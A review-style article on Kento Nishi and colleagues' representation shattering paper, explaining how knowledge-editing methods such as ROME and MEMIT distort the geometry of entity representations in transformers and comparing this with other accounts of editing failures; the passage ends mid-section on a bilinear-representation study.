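# Kento Nishi's representation shattering paper and its reception in model-editing research

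## What did Nishi and his co-authors find when they edited facts in a transformer?

Representation shattering is a proposed explanation for why language models get worse at recalling facts and at reasoning after someone edits a single fact in their weights. Nishi, Okawa and colleagues introduced the term in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) and published the paper's final version in July 2025. A model turns each input into a vector of internal activations, called its representation, and the representations of related entities often form a recognizable shape. Those of the twelve months, for example, lie roughly on a ring. Nishi and his five co-authors argue that editing one fact can bend or break such a shape for every entity on it. Most of their evidence comes from a small transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that they trained on invented data.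 They then looked for the same effect in larger, pretrained models.

### Knowledge editing and the four methods

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact, ideally without affecting anything else. Some of what a model learns is wrong or unwanted, and other facts go out of date after training ends. Editing is meant to fix these problems without retraining the model.

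When a fact is edited, it is often unclear what else should change. In an example from Nishi and his co-authors, an edit changes a model's answer for the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the model's other answers should now also put Miller on the Chicago Bulls, or say that the Bulls missed the finals that year. Earlier studies had used benchmarks to show that edits do damage. Nishi and his co-authors wanted to see what happens inside the model when an edit causes damage.

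Their main editing method was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Like other locate-then-edit methods, ROME first finds the layers thought to store a fact and then changes their weights by a formula. It edits the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every position in the text separately. ROME treats one MLP weight matrix W as a key-value store. The key vector k represents an entity such as Paris, and the product Wk, the value, carries what the model has stored about it.

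To make an edit, ROME computes a key k* for the entity by averaging over many contexts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other prompts that should stay the same. The last step changes the matrix:

Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is the uncentered covariance matrix of the keys, estimated from sample inputs, and it describes which directions the model's keys commonly occupy. ROME takes the gap between the value required for the new fact and the model's current value, and adds that gap to the output to the extent that the input resembles k*. The added matrix is one column times one row, hence "rank-one". Multiplying the edited matrix by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit succeeds at its target. For any other key k, the output shifts by λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The edit therefore also changes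 the output for an entity whose key overlaps with k*, and the change is larger when the gap is large.

The other three methods in the paper modify this recipe. MEMIT inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) describes PMET as refining how the change is allocated. When PMET searches for the new value, it optimizes the activations of the attention and MLP parts together but writes only the MLP's share into the weights. AlphaEdit takes a sample of keys to be preserved and projects the change onto directions those keys do not use, so that the values stored under them do not change.

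### The toy experiment

Nishi and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could list everything that one fact implies, which nobody can do for a commercial language model. Its 2,048 numbered entities are arranged in three circles, each with its own shuffled order. In each circle, eight relations link an entity to the neighbors one, two, three and four steps away, clockwise and anticlockwise, making 24 relations in all. For example, the relation "I_C2" leads to the entity two steps clockwise in circle I. The facts within a circle constrain one another so tightly that anyone who knows every entity's immediate neighbor can work out all the longer steps.

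Nishi and his co-authors trained a two-layer transformer with 24-dimensional embeddings to predict the next token in 100 million random walks through this world, written as alternating entities and relations. They then used three tests to measure what the model had learned.

Direct recall covers facts that appeared in training. Logical inference covers facts that follow from reversing a fact seen in training. For some pairs of neighbors, the training data stated only one direction, so the model might have read that B comes after A but never that A comes before B. Compositional inference covers chains of two relations that the authors held out, much like working out who a student's advisor's advisor is.

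Before any editing, the model scored nearly as well on the two inference tests as on direct recall, which suggests that it had learned the circles and not just a list of facts. Its representations support this. Nishi and his co-authors fixed a relation, ran every entity through the model and plotted the output of the second attention layer with Isomap, a technique that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while preserving distances along the surface they lie on. For all 24 relations, the points formed a ring in the order of the circle. The ring appeared only at the relation token and not at the entity token before it, which makes sense because the relation determines which of the three circles matters.

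The authors also checked that ROME's assumptions fit such a small model. They used causal tracing, which estimates how much each internal state contributes to the right answer. The estimated contribution was larger for the first layer's MLP than for the second's, and they made their edits in the first.

### What the edits did to accuracy

A corrective edit fixes a fact that the model learned wrongly. A counterfactual edit replaces the model's existing answer with one that conflicts with the rest of what it has learned. Nishi and his co-authors sorted their counterfactual edits by edit distance, the number of steps in the circle between the old answer and the new one. One of the three circles contained the edited fact, another supplied facts that the algorithm tried to preserve, and the third supplied test facts that played no part in the edit. They rotated the circles through these roles.

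Even corrective edits made the model less accurate. With ROME, they lowered direct recall by about 22 percentage points on average and compositional inference by about 30 points. The newer methods did much less harm. On test facts, MEMIT's corrective edits reduced direct recall by 6.5 points, AlphaEdit's by 3.8 and PMET's by 2.0.

Counterfactual edits did much more damage once the distance between the old and new answers exceeded 1. ROME lowered direct recall on the edited circle by about 1.5 points at distance 1, 67 points at distance 2, and 78 points at distance 4. The other methods showed a similar but slightly smaller drop, and even PMET lowered recall by 48 points at distance 2. Nishi and colleagues interpret this as an effect of inconsistency, because a new answer further from the old one contradicts more of the surrounding structure.

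That reading doesn't by itself explain why, with ROME, a corrective edit did far more damage than a counterfactual edit at distance 1, even though a corrective edit brings the model's answers closer to the true circle. Perhaps the model's mistakes were many steps from the right answers, so correcting them required a long move. If so, the damage comes from the length of the move within the model's own representation, whether or not the new fact is true.

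The damage was also almost as bad in circles that the edit did not concern. ROME's corrective edits caused losses of 21.95 points on the edited circle and 21.83 on the test circle. The paper counts the latter as harm to unrelated knowledge, but the same 2,048 entities sit in all three circles, so an "unrelated" fact here is a different fact about the same entities. The model's small size probably contributed to the losses, since one edit to one fact wiped out two thirds of what the network could recall. With 2,048 entities in 24-dimensional embeddings, keys must overlap heavily, and that overlap carries ROME's change from one entity to another. A large language model has thousands of dimensions to spread its keys over.

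### How the paper measures shattering

To connect the lost accuracy with the geometry, Nishi and his co-authors first compared pictures of the representations in three models that had high, middling and low accuracy after a corrective edit. The most accurate model still had its ring, and the lower a model's accuracy, the more distorted its ring was.

The main figures plot only the entities that the edited model gave as answers to a set of prompts, because raw Isomap plots of the rings overlap and are hard to read. When an edited model answers wrongly, its plot uses those wrong answers, so a broken ring partly reflects the errors it is meant to explain. The paper also includes the raw plots, where the points flatten and cluster as edit distance grows, so the effect does not depend on this restriction.

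The numerical measure is R(D*). Let D∅ be the table of distances between every pair of entities before the edit, and D* the same table afterwards. Then

R(D*) = ||D* − D∅|| / ||D∅||

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add them up and take the root. R is thus the change in the table relative to the size of the original table.

If four entities A, B, C and D are evenly spaced in that order on a circle of radius 1, neighbors are 1.41 apart in a straight line and opposite pairs are 2 apart. Swapping A and B leaves the distances AB and CD unchanged and changes each of the other four by 0.59. Counting each pair once, the root of the summed squares is 1.17 for the changes and 4 for the original distances, so R is about 0.29, even though the four points still form the same square. (If distances are measured along the circle, as in Isomap, R is 0.58.) If every original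 distance doubles instead, R is 1, although every entity keeps its neighbors. R is also 1 if all four points collapse into one.

So R combines changes in which entity occupies which position, changes in scale and changes in shape. Uniform enlargement, which need not harm any answer, can produce the same R as total collapse. "Shattering" suggests a change in shape, but R alone cannot show that one occurred, so the plots still matter.

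It is also unclear whether the published values of R are ratios or percentages, because the tables give no unit. For ROME on the edited circle, R is 1.80 at distance 1, 21.93 at distance 2 and 27.90 at distance 4. The value at distance 2 would mean that the distances between entities grew at least twentyfold overall if it is a ratio, or changed by about 22% if it is a percentage. Percentages seem more likely, because the accuracy columns also give percentage points without a percent sign, and a twentyfold expansion does not fit well with plots in which points cluster. Comparisons between methods and between distances hold either way.

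Among models given corrective edits with ROME, those with more shattering tended to lose more accuracy. A linear fit explains about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss between edited models (r² = 0.905).

### Does the distortion cause the loss?

Nishi and colleagues hypothesize that language models embed related entities on a manifold (a smooth shape such as a ring), that editing distorts this manifold, and that the distortion grows with the distance between the old fact and the new one. They propose this as the mechanism behind the lost abilities, but say they do not claim a formal proof.

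Nishi and his co-authors measured the rings at a point between the edited weights and the model's output, so any effect of the edit on the answers to these prompts had to pass through activations at or near that point. But the experiments vary the edit and never the geometry alone, so it is unclear whether the broken geometry does the harm or only accompanies it. It might only accompany the harm because, in ROME's formula, a larger gap between v* and Wk* means a larger change to the weights, which could both disturb the distances and spoil the answers.

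The authors' comparison of the four methods allows a rougher check. The table gives the percentage-point change in direct recall on test facts, followed by R for the same circle.

| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −1.75; R 1.84 | −67.00; R 21.89 | −76.12; R 26.52 | −77.90; R 28.68 |
| MEMIT | −1.19; R 1.85 | −51.85; R 7.49 | −63.96; R 8.35 | −70.26; R 7.70 |
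| AlphaEdit | −0.92; R 1.83 | −47.53; R 6.89 | −59.57; R 7.60 | −66.09; R 6.99 |
| PMET | −0.98; R 1.83 | −43.40; R 6.14 | −44.29; R 5.75 | −52.67; R 6.31 |

R and the loss rise together for every method from distance 1 to distance 2, which fits the hypothesis well. The ranking of methods also fits, since ROME causes the most shattering and the most harm, and PMET the least of both. Beyond distance 2, R and the loss no longer rise together consistently. MEMIT's R barely changes between distances 2 and 4 while the model loses another 18 points of recall, and AlphaEdit shows the same pattern. The authors write that the link between edit distance and shattering "robustly holds for all methods", but in this table only ROME's R rises at every step. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, R rises slightly at distance 3 and falls back at distance 4. For PMET, it dips at distance 3 and then recovers.

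The problem is clearer when comparing methods, because MEMIT at distance 4 did slightly more damage than ROME at distance 2 but caused only about a third as much shattering. If distortion causes the loss, then either R misses some of the distortion that matters, the damage levels off once the ring is gone, or something else also contributes. The first explanation is quite plausible because R mixes scale and shape, so ROME's R may be higher simply because it stretches the distances more than the other methods do.

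In a summary for general readers, Nishi and colleagues write that the degree of shattering predicts how far accuracy falls and could serve as a warning signal for risky edits. The correlation supports this for corrective edits with ROME. However, a single warning threshold would not work for all methods. Under MEMIT, a shattering value near 8 accompanies an accuracy loss of up to 70 points, while ROME's values at distance 2 are nearly three times as high for a similar loss.

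### Tests on pretrained models

The 2024 version of the paper also tested GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Nishi and his co-authors used ROME to change its answers about which month follows which. The ring of months survived edits that shifted an answer by up to three months, but broke at four and five. Accuracy on a separate reasoning task declined gradually, with a noticeable drop at distance 4, where the ring broke. In the toy model the ring broke between distances 1 and 2, so the threshold evidently differs between models.

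For the final version, they switched to Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and the MEMIT editing method. They made 36 counterfactual edits to prompts of the form "January is followed two months later by the month of", with edit distances from 1 to 3. They examined the representations at layer 19, the first layer with a clear ring, and found that shattering increased with edit distance. They also scored the edited models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used multiple-choice test. Llama is the only pretrained model for which the final paper reports both a measure of general ability and the geometry of the representations.

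Shattering also increased with distance in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer and carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Nishi and his co-authors did not run a reasoning benchmark on it, because this version of Mamba was not trained to follow instructions, so it remains unclear whether shattering comes with lost ability in this architecture.

Rings are unusually neat, and much of what people know has other shapes, so the last test used a tree of five European countries with five large cities each. Nishi and his co-authors used ROME to move cities to the wrong country in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They could see no tree in the model's representations, so they measured the distance of each edit on the Isomap plot, where Spain lies closer to France than the United Kingdom does. Moving Paris to either country made the arrangement of cities and countries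 collapse inward, and moving it to the United Kingdom distorted the arrangement more. Across all 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country shattered the representations 1.15 times as much, on average, as moving it to the closest.

That difference is small, and part of it may come from the measure, because R includes the edited city's own distances. With 30 places on the map, 29 of the 435 pairs involve Paris, and moving Paris further away changes those 29 distances more even if nothing else moves. This hardly matters in the toy world, where one entity accounts for about a thousandth of the pairs, but with 25 cities or twelve months it could explain some of the extra shattering at longer distances. The inward collapse of the other places is better evidence of shattering, because moving Paris alone would not produce it.

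## How does shattering compare with other explanations of editing failures?

Nishi and colleagues set out to explain three kinds of editing failure: the model doesn't infer what follows from the edited fact, it loses unrelated abilities, or it breaks altogether. Shattering explains some of these failures better than others.

### The failures that the paper set out to explain

When a footballer changes clubs, the country he lives in may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such implied changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark of 5,000 edits with test questions for each. Some questions check that implied facts change. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also call him the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Others check that facts don't change when they shouldn't,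 so giving the musician Prince a new sibling should leave his mother the same. The three editing methods tested, on five models, usually inserted the new fact but did poorly on most of the other tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best, although it also left many implied facts wrong.

Damage to unrelated abilities is a different problem. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited three models with four methods and tested them on eight tasks, including school mathematics, summarization and sentiment analysis. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. One method, which alters individual neurons, brought scores on all eight tasks close to zero after a single edit.

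The third failure is model collapse, the broad loss of ability after one or more edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that sequential editing (applying many edits to the same model one after another) damages the model in two phases. At first the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly becomes incoherent, and further edits stop working.

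Shattering best fits the damage to unrelated abilities. It poorly explains why implied facts fail to change, because in those cases the edit has changed too little. An edit that altered one answer and nothing else would leave R(D*), the paper's measure of shattering, near zero and still fail many of Cohen's tests. A perfect edit with many consequences might have to move the representations of several entities, which would raise R(D*). *ChainEdit* (2025) separates beneficial ripple effects from harmful ones, a distinction that R(D*) doesn't capture.

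### The authors' four-step account

Nishi and colleagues place shattering at the end of a chain of four claims:

1. Transformers store facts as key-value pairs in their MLP layers.
2. Models share parameters between facts, so unrelated facts end up in overlapping directions.
3. Related entities form structured shapes, such as rings and hierarchies, which help the model combine facts.
4. Editing methods change weights locally and deform these shapes, which harms unedited facts stored in the same regions.

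The first two claims come from earlier work and also underlie several of the rival explanations. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had already linked side effects to geometry, tracing unwanted changes to correlations between facts in the model's latent space. Nishi and his co-authors add a focus on the shape that a whole set of entities forms, and on how far an edit moves one entity along it.

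### Updates that are too large

Several researchers blame the size of the weight change. Gu and colleagues argue that edits alter the weights too much and overfit the model to the new facts. Their remedy keeps only the parts of an update that are largest relative to the existing weights and sets the rest to zero. This substantially reduced the side effects and kept over 94% of the editing performance.

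In *The Fall of ROME*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a more specific fault. ROME's formula divides the update by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, where k* is the key for the edited entity. The official code used two versions of k*: one averaged over prompts with random text before the entity's name, and one computed from the name alone. The two are usually similar, but in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J they differ sharply when the name is a single token at the start of the prompt, probably because the first token can't draw on any other token. This makes the denominator nearly zero.

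In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary edits, while the numerator only doubled. Dividing these averages gives an update about 500 times as large for the edits that caused collapse. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,000 after one edit, but it stayed below 71 when Yang and his co-authors used the averaged key throughout. Even with this repair, only 5% of the edits that had caused collapse worked in GPT-2 XL until the researchers also put random text in front of the test prompts.

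The fault in ROME's code matters for shattering because ROME caused the largest losses in the toy experiment. But the other three methods also did heavy damage at longer edit distances, so the fault can't explain the whole pattern. It also can't explain why damage grows with the distance between the old and new answers, since the fault depends on where the entity's name appears in the prompt.

Over a long sequence of edits, weights can grow too large even if the editing code has no bug. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applied 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, always increased. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that sequentially editing Llama 3 8B with MEMIT increased the norm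 more than tenfold, while AlphaEdit doubled it.

The activations changed as well. Gupta and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of two layers an activation came from. The classifiers were almost always right on the unedited GPT-2 XL, but after 2,000 ROME edits they began to assign activations to the wrong layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the activations had moved to different regions of the representation space. This is compatible with shattering but isn't the same thing, because if every activation shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the classifiers could fail while the distances between entities, and therefore R(D*), stayed the same.

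Weight growth isn't always harmful. Ordinary further training also enlarged the weights of Llama 2, apparently without damage, and Gupta and his co-authors suspect that the damage starts when a few matrices grow while the rest of the model stays frozen. The best evidence that growth contributes to collapse comes from preventing that growth. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), controlling the norms delayed degradation more than fourfold on average. With this control, a model went through streams of about 19,000 and 21,000 single edits without clear degradation.

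Weight growth also depends on how an editing method handles earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier ones. They grow at most logarithmically if the method uses earlier edits to regularize new ones, and stay bounded if the result is equivalent to making all the edits in one batch. In tests over 10,000 edits, the three approaches ranked in the same order by weight growth.

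### Facts that overlap, and what editors protect

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, locate the cause in the model's storage. A network can hold more facts than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, independent. This is called superposition. Hu and his co-authors extended ROME's formula to a series of edits and worked out how far they shift the value stored for some other fact j:

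Δⱼ = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ

Here δᵢ is the gap between the value that edit i requires and the value the model currently produces, and p measures how much the two keys overlap. The edit does not change the value for fact j if p is 0, and shifts it as much as the target's value if p is 1.

Among 128 facts tested in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the measured overlap p between most pairs was close to zero, but every layer examined had exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. An edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French. Larger models in the same family generally had less overlap, which suggests that edits should interfere less as models grow.

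Hu and his co-authors call superposition the fundamental reason repeated editing fails. Their algebra shows how interference arises, but not how much of it causes a model to fail.

Editors try to limit interference through C, which they estimate from a sample of text. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moir* that the usual sample, Wikipedia, covers encyclopedic facts well but gives little protection to mathematics and code. They add that it misses changes to the model's internal activity made by post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

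To test this, they kept the editing methods and changed only the text used to compute C, replacing it with text the model itself generated from a single random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batch mode, Qwen3-8B still solved 79.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, compared with 10.9% when C was computed from Wikipedia. General knowledge scores stayed near their original level with both kinds of text.

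Wikipedia's narrowness is part of the problem. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, OLMo 2's GSM8K accuracy was 35.2% with Wikipedia and 48.5% with a sample of the model's actual pretraining data. Text generated by the model often did better still, which Kwon and his co-authors attribute to post-training. But even with the model's own text, OLMo 2's combined score on six general benchmarks fell from 0.91 after 1,000 MEMIT edits to 0.16 after 5,000. The experiments covered only two editing methods, on instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

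### Weak directions and the case for retrieval

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer another geometric explanation. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and her co-authors argue that a small edit can swamp the normal signal in the weak directions. They measure this with a relative change rate:

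R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

They run n inputs through the unedited model and find the principal directions of its activations. The singular value σ_k describes how much the activations vary along direction k, so σ_k/√n is their typical size there. The number c_k is how far the edit moves an activation along that direction. If R_k is 1, the edit has moved the activation along direction k by as much as its typical size there.

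In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical activation along a direction, σ_k, ranges from 303 down to 0.0000076, measured on 100,000 inputs. A shift equal to 1% of the typical activation along the strongest direction is therefore about 400,000 times the typical activation along the weakest. This may matter little, because a direction with almost no signal may carry nothing that the model uses, and the paper says it does not assume that weak directions are meaningful. The "dimensional collapse" in its theory is mild in most of the layers it lists for this model. The effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions in use, is 3,099 out of 4,096 in layer 10 and falls to 1,023 in the last layer.

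R_k and R(D*) have similar symbols but measure different things. R_k compares a change along one direction with the usual variation along that direction, regardless of which entities are involved. R(D*) compares distances between a chosen set of entities, so the large distances dominate it. An edit that disturbs only a direction with very little usual variation can therefore produce a very large R_k and barely change R(D*).

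As evidence that the distortion matters, Ren and her co-authors compared the median R_k with performance during sequential editing. For ROME, larger values were associated with worse scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was statistically significant. Distortion and damage would both tend to rise as edits accumulate, so the ROME correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other.

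The same paper compares weight editing with SCR, a method that stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. The table gives results for sequential editing of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on a question-answering dataset. GRACE also stores edits outside the original weights, but as internal activations instead of text.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Reasoning from new facts | Average |
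|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.2 |

SCR also scored higher after a single edit, averaging 56.6 against 26.0 for the best weight-editing method. Three of the paper's five authors had proposed SCR, but the gap is large, and it agrees with Cohen's earlier finding that stating a fact in the prompt works better than writing it into the weights. SCR is slower to answer because the model has to search its store and read a longer prompt. GRACE's results suggest that leaving the weights alone isn't enough and the model also needs the new fact in a form it can reason with.

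This comparison is good evidence for using retrieval in practice, but it doesn't help to choose between the explanations. Under all of them, changes to the weights cause the damage, so a method that leaves the weights unchanged should do less. AlphaEdit is also a partial exception to the paper's claim that weight editing consistently harms core abilities, since it kept mathematical accuracy close to the original after 100 edits.

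### The closest independent comparison

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, ran an experiment much like the toy study, without citing it. They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on facts about an invented world of 200 entities and 50 relations, then edited facts with ROME. The facts formed two kinds of random network. In one, every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. In the other, a few entities had far more links than the rest, as in much real-world knowledge.

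Takahashi and his co-authors found much more local damage than the toy study did. Depending on the model, only 17% to 57% of other facts about the edited entity survived, while at least 99% of facts that shared only the edited relation did. In the toy study, ROME harmed recall almost equally in all three circles. The most likely reason for the difference is that keys were crowded in the toy model, since Takahashi's study used a tenth as many entities and larger networks. If so, the toy study exaggerates how far the damage from one edit spreads.

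Overlapping keys explain part of this local pattern. In one six-layer model, ROME's update had an average magnitude of 19.2 on facts about the edited entity and 3.8 on facts that shared its relation. In the 24-layer model with uneven links, the magnitudes were much closer, at 5.9 and 4.7, but survival was 17% for facts about the edited entity and over 99% for the others. So the update's magnitude can't fully explain which facts survive, and something about the affected facts must also matter.

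They also measured how far each edit moved the entity's own representation, which bears directly on shattering. In the networks with uneven links, larger moves were associated with more damage in the 6- and 12-layer models (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.71), but not in the 24-layer model. In the evenly linked networks, the correlation was about 0.3 at every model size. These results partly support the idea that larger moves do more harm.

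They also report that facts with distorted representations were more vulnerable. They measure distortion by dividing the change in the model's representation of the answer by the change in its representation of the entity. This ratio averaged 1.64 for affected facts and 1.42 for unaffected ones in one six-layer model, and it was also higher for affected facts in the other models. But the measure uses representations from after the edit, and if a fact's answer has changed, the representation of that answer will have changed more too. The result therefore doesn't establish that the distortion existed before the edit and made the fact fragile.

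The number of links an entity had predicted damage better. In the networks with uneven links, its rank correlation with damage was between 0.82 and 0.94. Cohen and colleagues had similarly defined an edit's severity as the number of other facts it should change. The toy study complements this result. Every entity there has the same 24 relations, so differences in the number of links can't explain why damage grows with edit distance.

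### Where the explanations agree and differ

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. A faulty denominator or repeated editing makes the update large, overlapping keys spread it to other facts, and a poor choice of protected text lets it affect abilities that the edit was not meant to change. Shattering describes what then happens to the arrangement of the entities. Ren and her co-authors write that shattering would make the damage worse than their theory predicts.

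The explanations differ on what the damage should depend on. Hu and colleagues point to the overlap between keys and the gap between old and new values, while Kwon and colleagues point to the text used to compute C. The latter found that the same edits, with the same old and new answers, did far more damage with one text than with the other, which is hard to explain mainly by edit distance. The damage also fell mainly on mathematics and code. If editing mostly bends the shapes formed by related entities, encyclopedic knowledge should suffer first, since the edits changed it. The shattering hypothesis doesn't strictly rule out greater damage to mathematics and code, because it doesn't specify which abilities share regions with the edited facts.

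Shattering adds a prediction based on edit distance, which someone who knows how the entities relate can estimate before editing the model. However, Hu's formula would produce the same pattern if more distant answers require larger gaps between old and new values, even if the shape of the representations played no part.

Shattering also explains little so far about long sequences of edits. Most of the toy-model evidence comes from single edits, and that model would be poorly suited to studying accumulation because one edit can already ruin it. The Llama 3 test applied edits in sequence, in batches of four, but only a few dozen in total. Neither experiment shows whether distortions from thousands of edits add up, cancel out or level off, or why a model that has declined slowly suddenly collapses. Norm growth currently explains the collapse better, because controlling that growth delays it.

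## How has the paper been received and used?

### Publication and authorship

Nishi and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in October 2024 and last revised it in June 2025. They presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, in Vancouver on July 15, 2025. It appears in volume 267 of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*.

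Between the first and last versions, the main test on a pretrained model moved from GPT-2 and ROME to Llama 3 and MEMIT. Nishi and coauthors chose MEMIT because earlier studies had most consistently found lost abilities after batches of edits applied in sequence. The conclusion of the final version also adds that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, a method from 2025, is a promising alternative to locate-then-edit methods.

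According to the paper's contributions note, Nishi led the experiments on the synthetic world and proposed the shattering hypothesis with Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Hidenori Tanaka, who supervised the work. Nishi and Lubana conceived the project. Nishi and Maya Okawa designed and ran the tests on real-world data.

Nishi and coauthors hoped that other researchers would test new editing methods on similar synthetic worlds. They thought a method that fails such a simple test probably shouldn't be trusted at scale. The test would be very strict, since all four methods they tried did badly in such a crowded model, and a method could fail it and still work tolerably in practice.

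### Citations that don't test the idea

The citations show that other researchers found the idea useful, but citations alone don't add evidence for it. None of the citing papers discussed here repeats the toy experiment or reports R(D*) among its main results.

*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) lists the paper in an appendix with six other reports of side effects. *COMPKE* introduces a benchmark of 11,924 questions that require a model to combine facts after an edit, for example to name the schools that two people both attended. After one such edit with MEMIT, a small Qwen model answered with all the schools it had just learned for one of the two people, including one the other person had never attended. This resembles the loss of compositional inference in the toy model. However, Cheng and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting, and they measured only the model's answers,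 so their results can't show whether distorted geometry contributed.

Ren and colleagues, who mention shattering only in passing, found that the weakest principal directions of a model's activations drift quickly during sequential editing. This is independent evidence that editing changes the geometry of pretrained models, but it doesn't show what happens to the arrangement of particular entities.

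Two other papers cite Nishi's paper: *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). The second is about how models memorize, which suggests that Nishi's work has some readers outside model editing.

### Contradictions without any change to the weights

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, cite the representation shattering paper for the claim that a model's parameters form an interwoven network of logic and context. This is a loose reading, because the original finding concerns the activations for related entities, not the parameters. But one of their experiments is relevant to how much shattering can explain.

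One study examined edited models that contradict themselves. Such a model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, as the edit requires, and then add that it is really in Paris. When asked direct questions, edited Llama 3.1 8B models reversed themselves this way in 4% to 29% of answers, depending on the editing method. Reversals were much more common when the question mentioned both the old and the new answer.

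Li and colleagues tested whether damage from editing was responsible by forcing unedited models to begin their answers with the new fact. Qwen 2.5 7B then contradicted itself 95.6% of the time. When they added a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%.

Since the weights in this control never changed, shattering can't have caused these contradictions. But the control doesn't imitate an edit well, because an unedited model still stores the fact that the tower is in Paris and is likely to correct a false sentence at the start of its answer. The edited models contradicted themselves much less often, which suggests that editing does more than insert a false sentence into the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can contradict itself because the knowledge around a new fact has stayed the same, but not that distortion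 is harmless when an edit changes the weights.

The proposed remedy is to train the change more thoroughly. A copy of the model that can read the explanatory story generates answers, and the edited model learns to answer the same way without the story. In the best case, this reduced contradictions to 1.8% and raised accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions to 83.5%. If the toy study is right that moving facts distorts the shapes around them, this more extensive training might distort those shapes more, or it might move related facts together and keep the shapes intact. The paper's main measures cover only the answers, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

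### Does it matter how the model stored the facts?

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these papers to testing the shattering paper's claims. It cites the shattering paper as evidence that editing can break the structure of a model's knowledge, and it calls for editing algorithms that respect that structure. Its own experiment tests whether the structure a model has before an edit affects how well the edit works.

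They trained 27 transformers, each with about 206 million parameters, on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten members each. For half of the families, they left out every statement naming someone's father or mother. A model could still infer these facts from others. For example, if B is A's husband and C is B's son, then B is C's father. All the models memorized their training data, but many could not infer the missing facts. Some inferred them almost perfectly, but only when trained with enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

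Kim and colleagues then looked for a bilinear structure in the activations. For each relation r, they fitted a matrix M_r that scores a pair of entities:

f_r(s, o) = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the representations of the two entities, and the score should be near 1 if the relation holds between them and near 0 if it doesn't. This structure helps with inference because the transposed matrix can represent the reverse relation, and the product of two matrices a chain of two relations. In a model that had inferred the missing facts, the matrices picked out the right relative more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with about 33% for guessing within the family. In a model that had failed to infer them, the matrices did little better than guessing.

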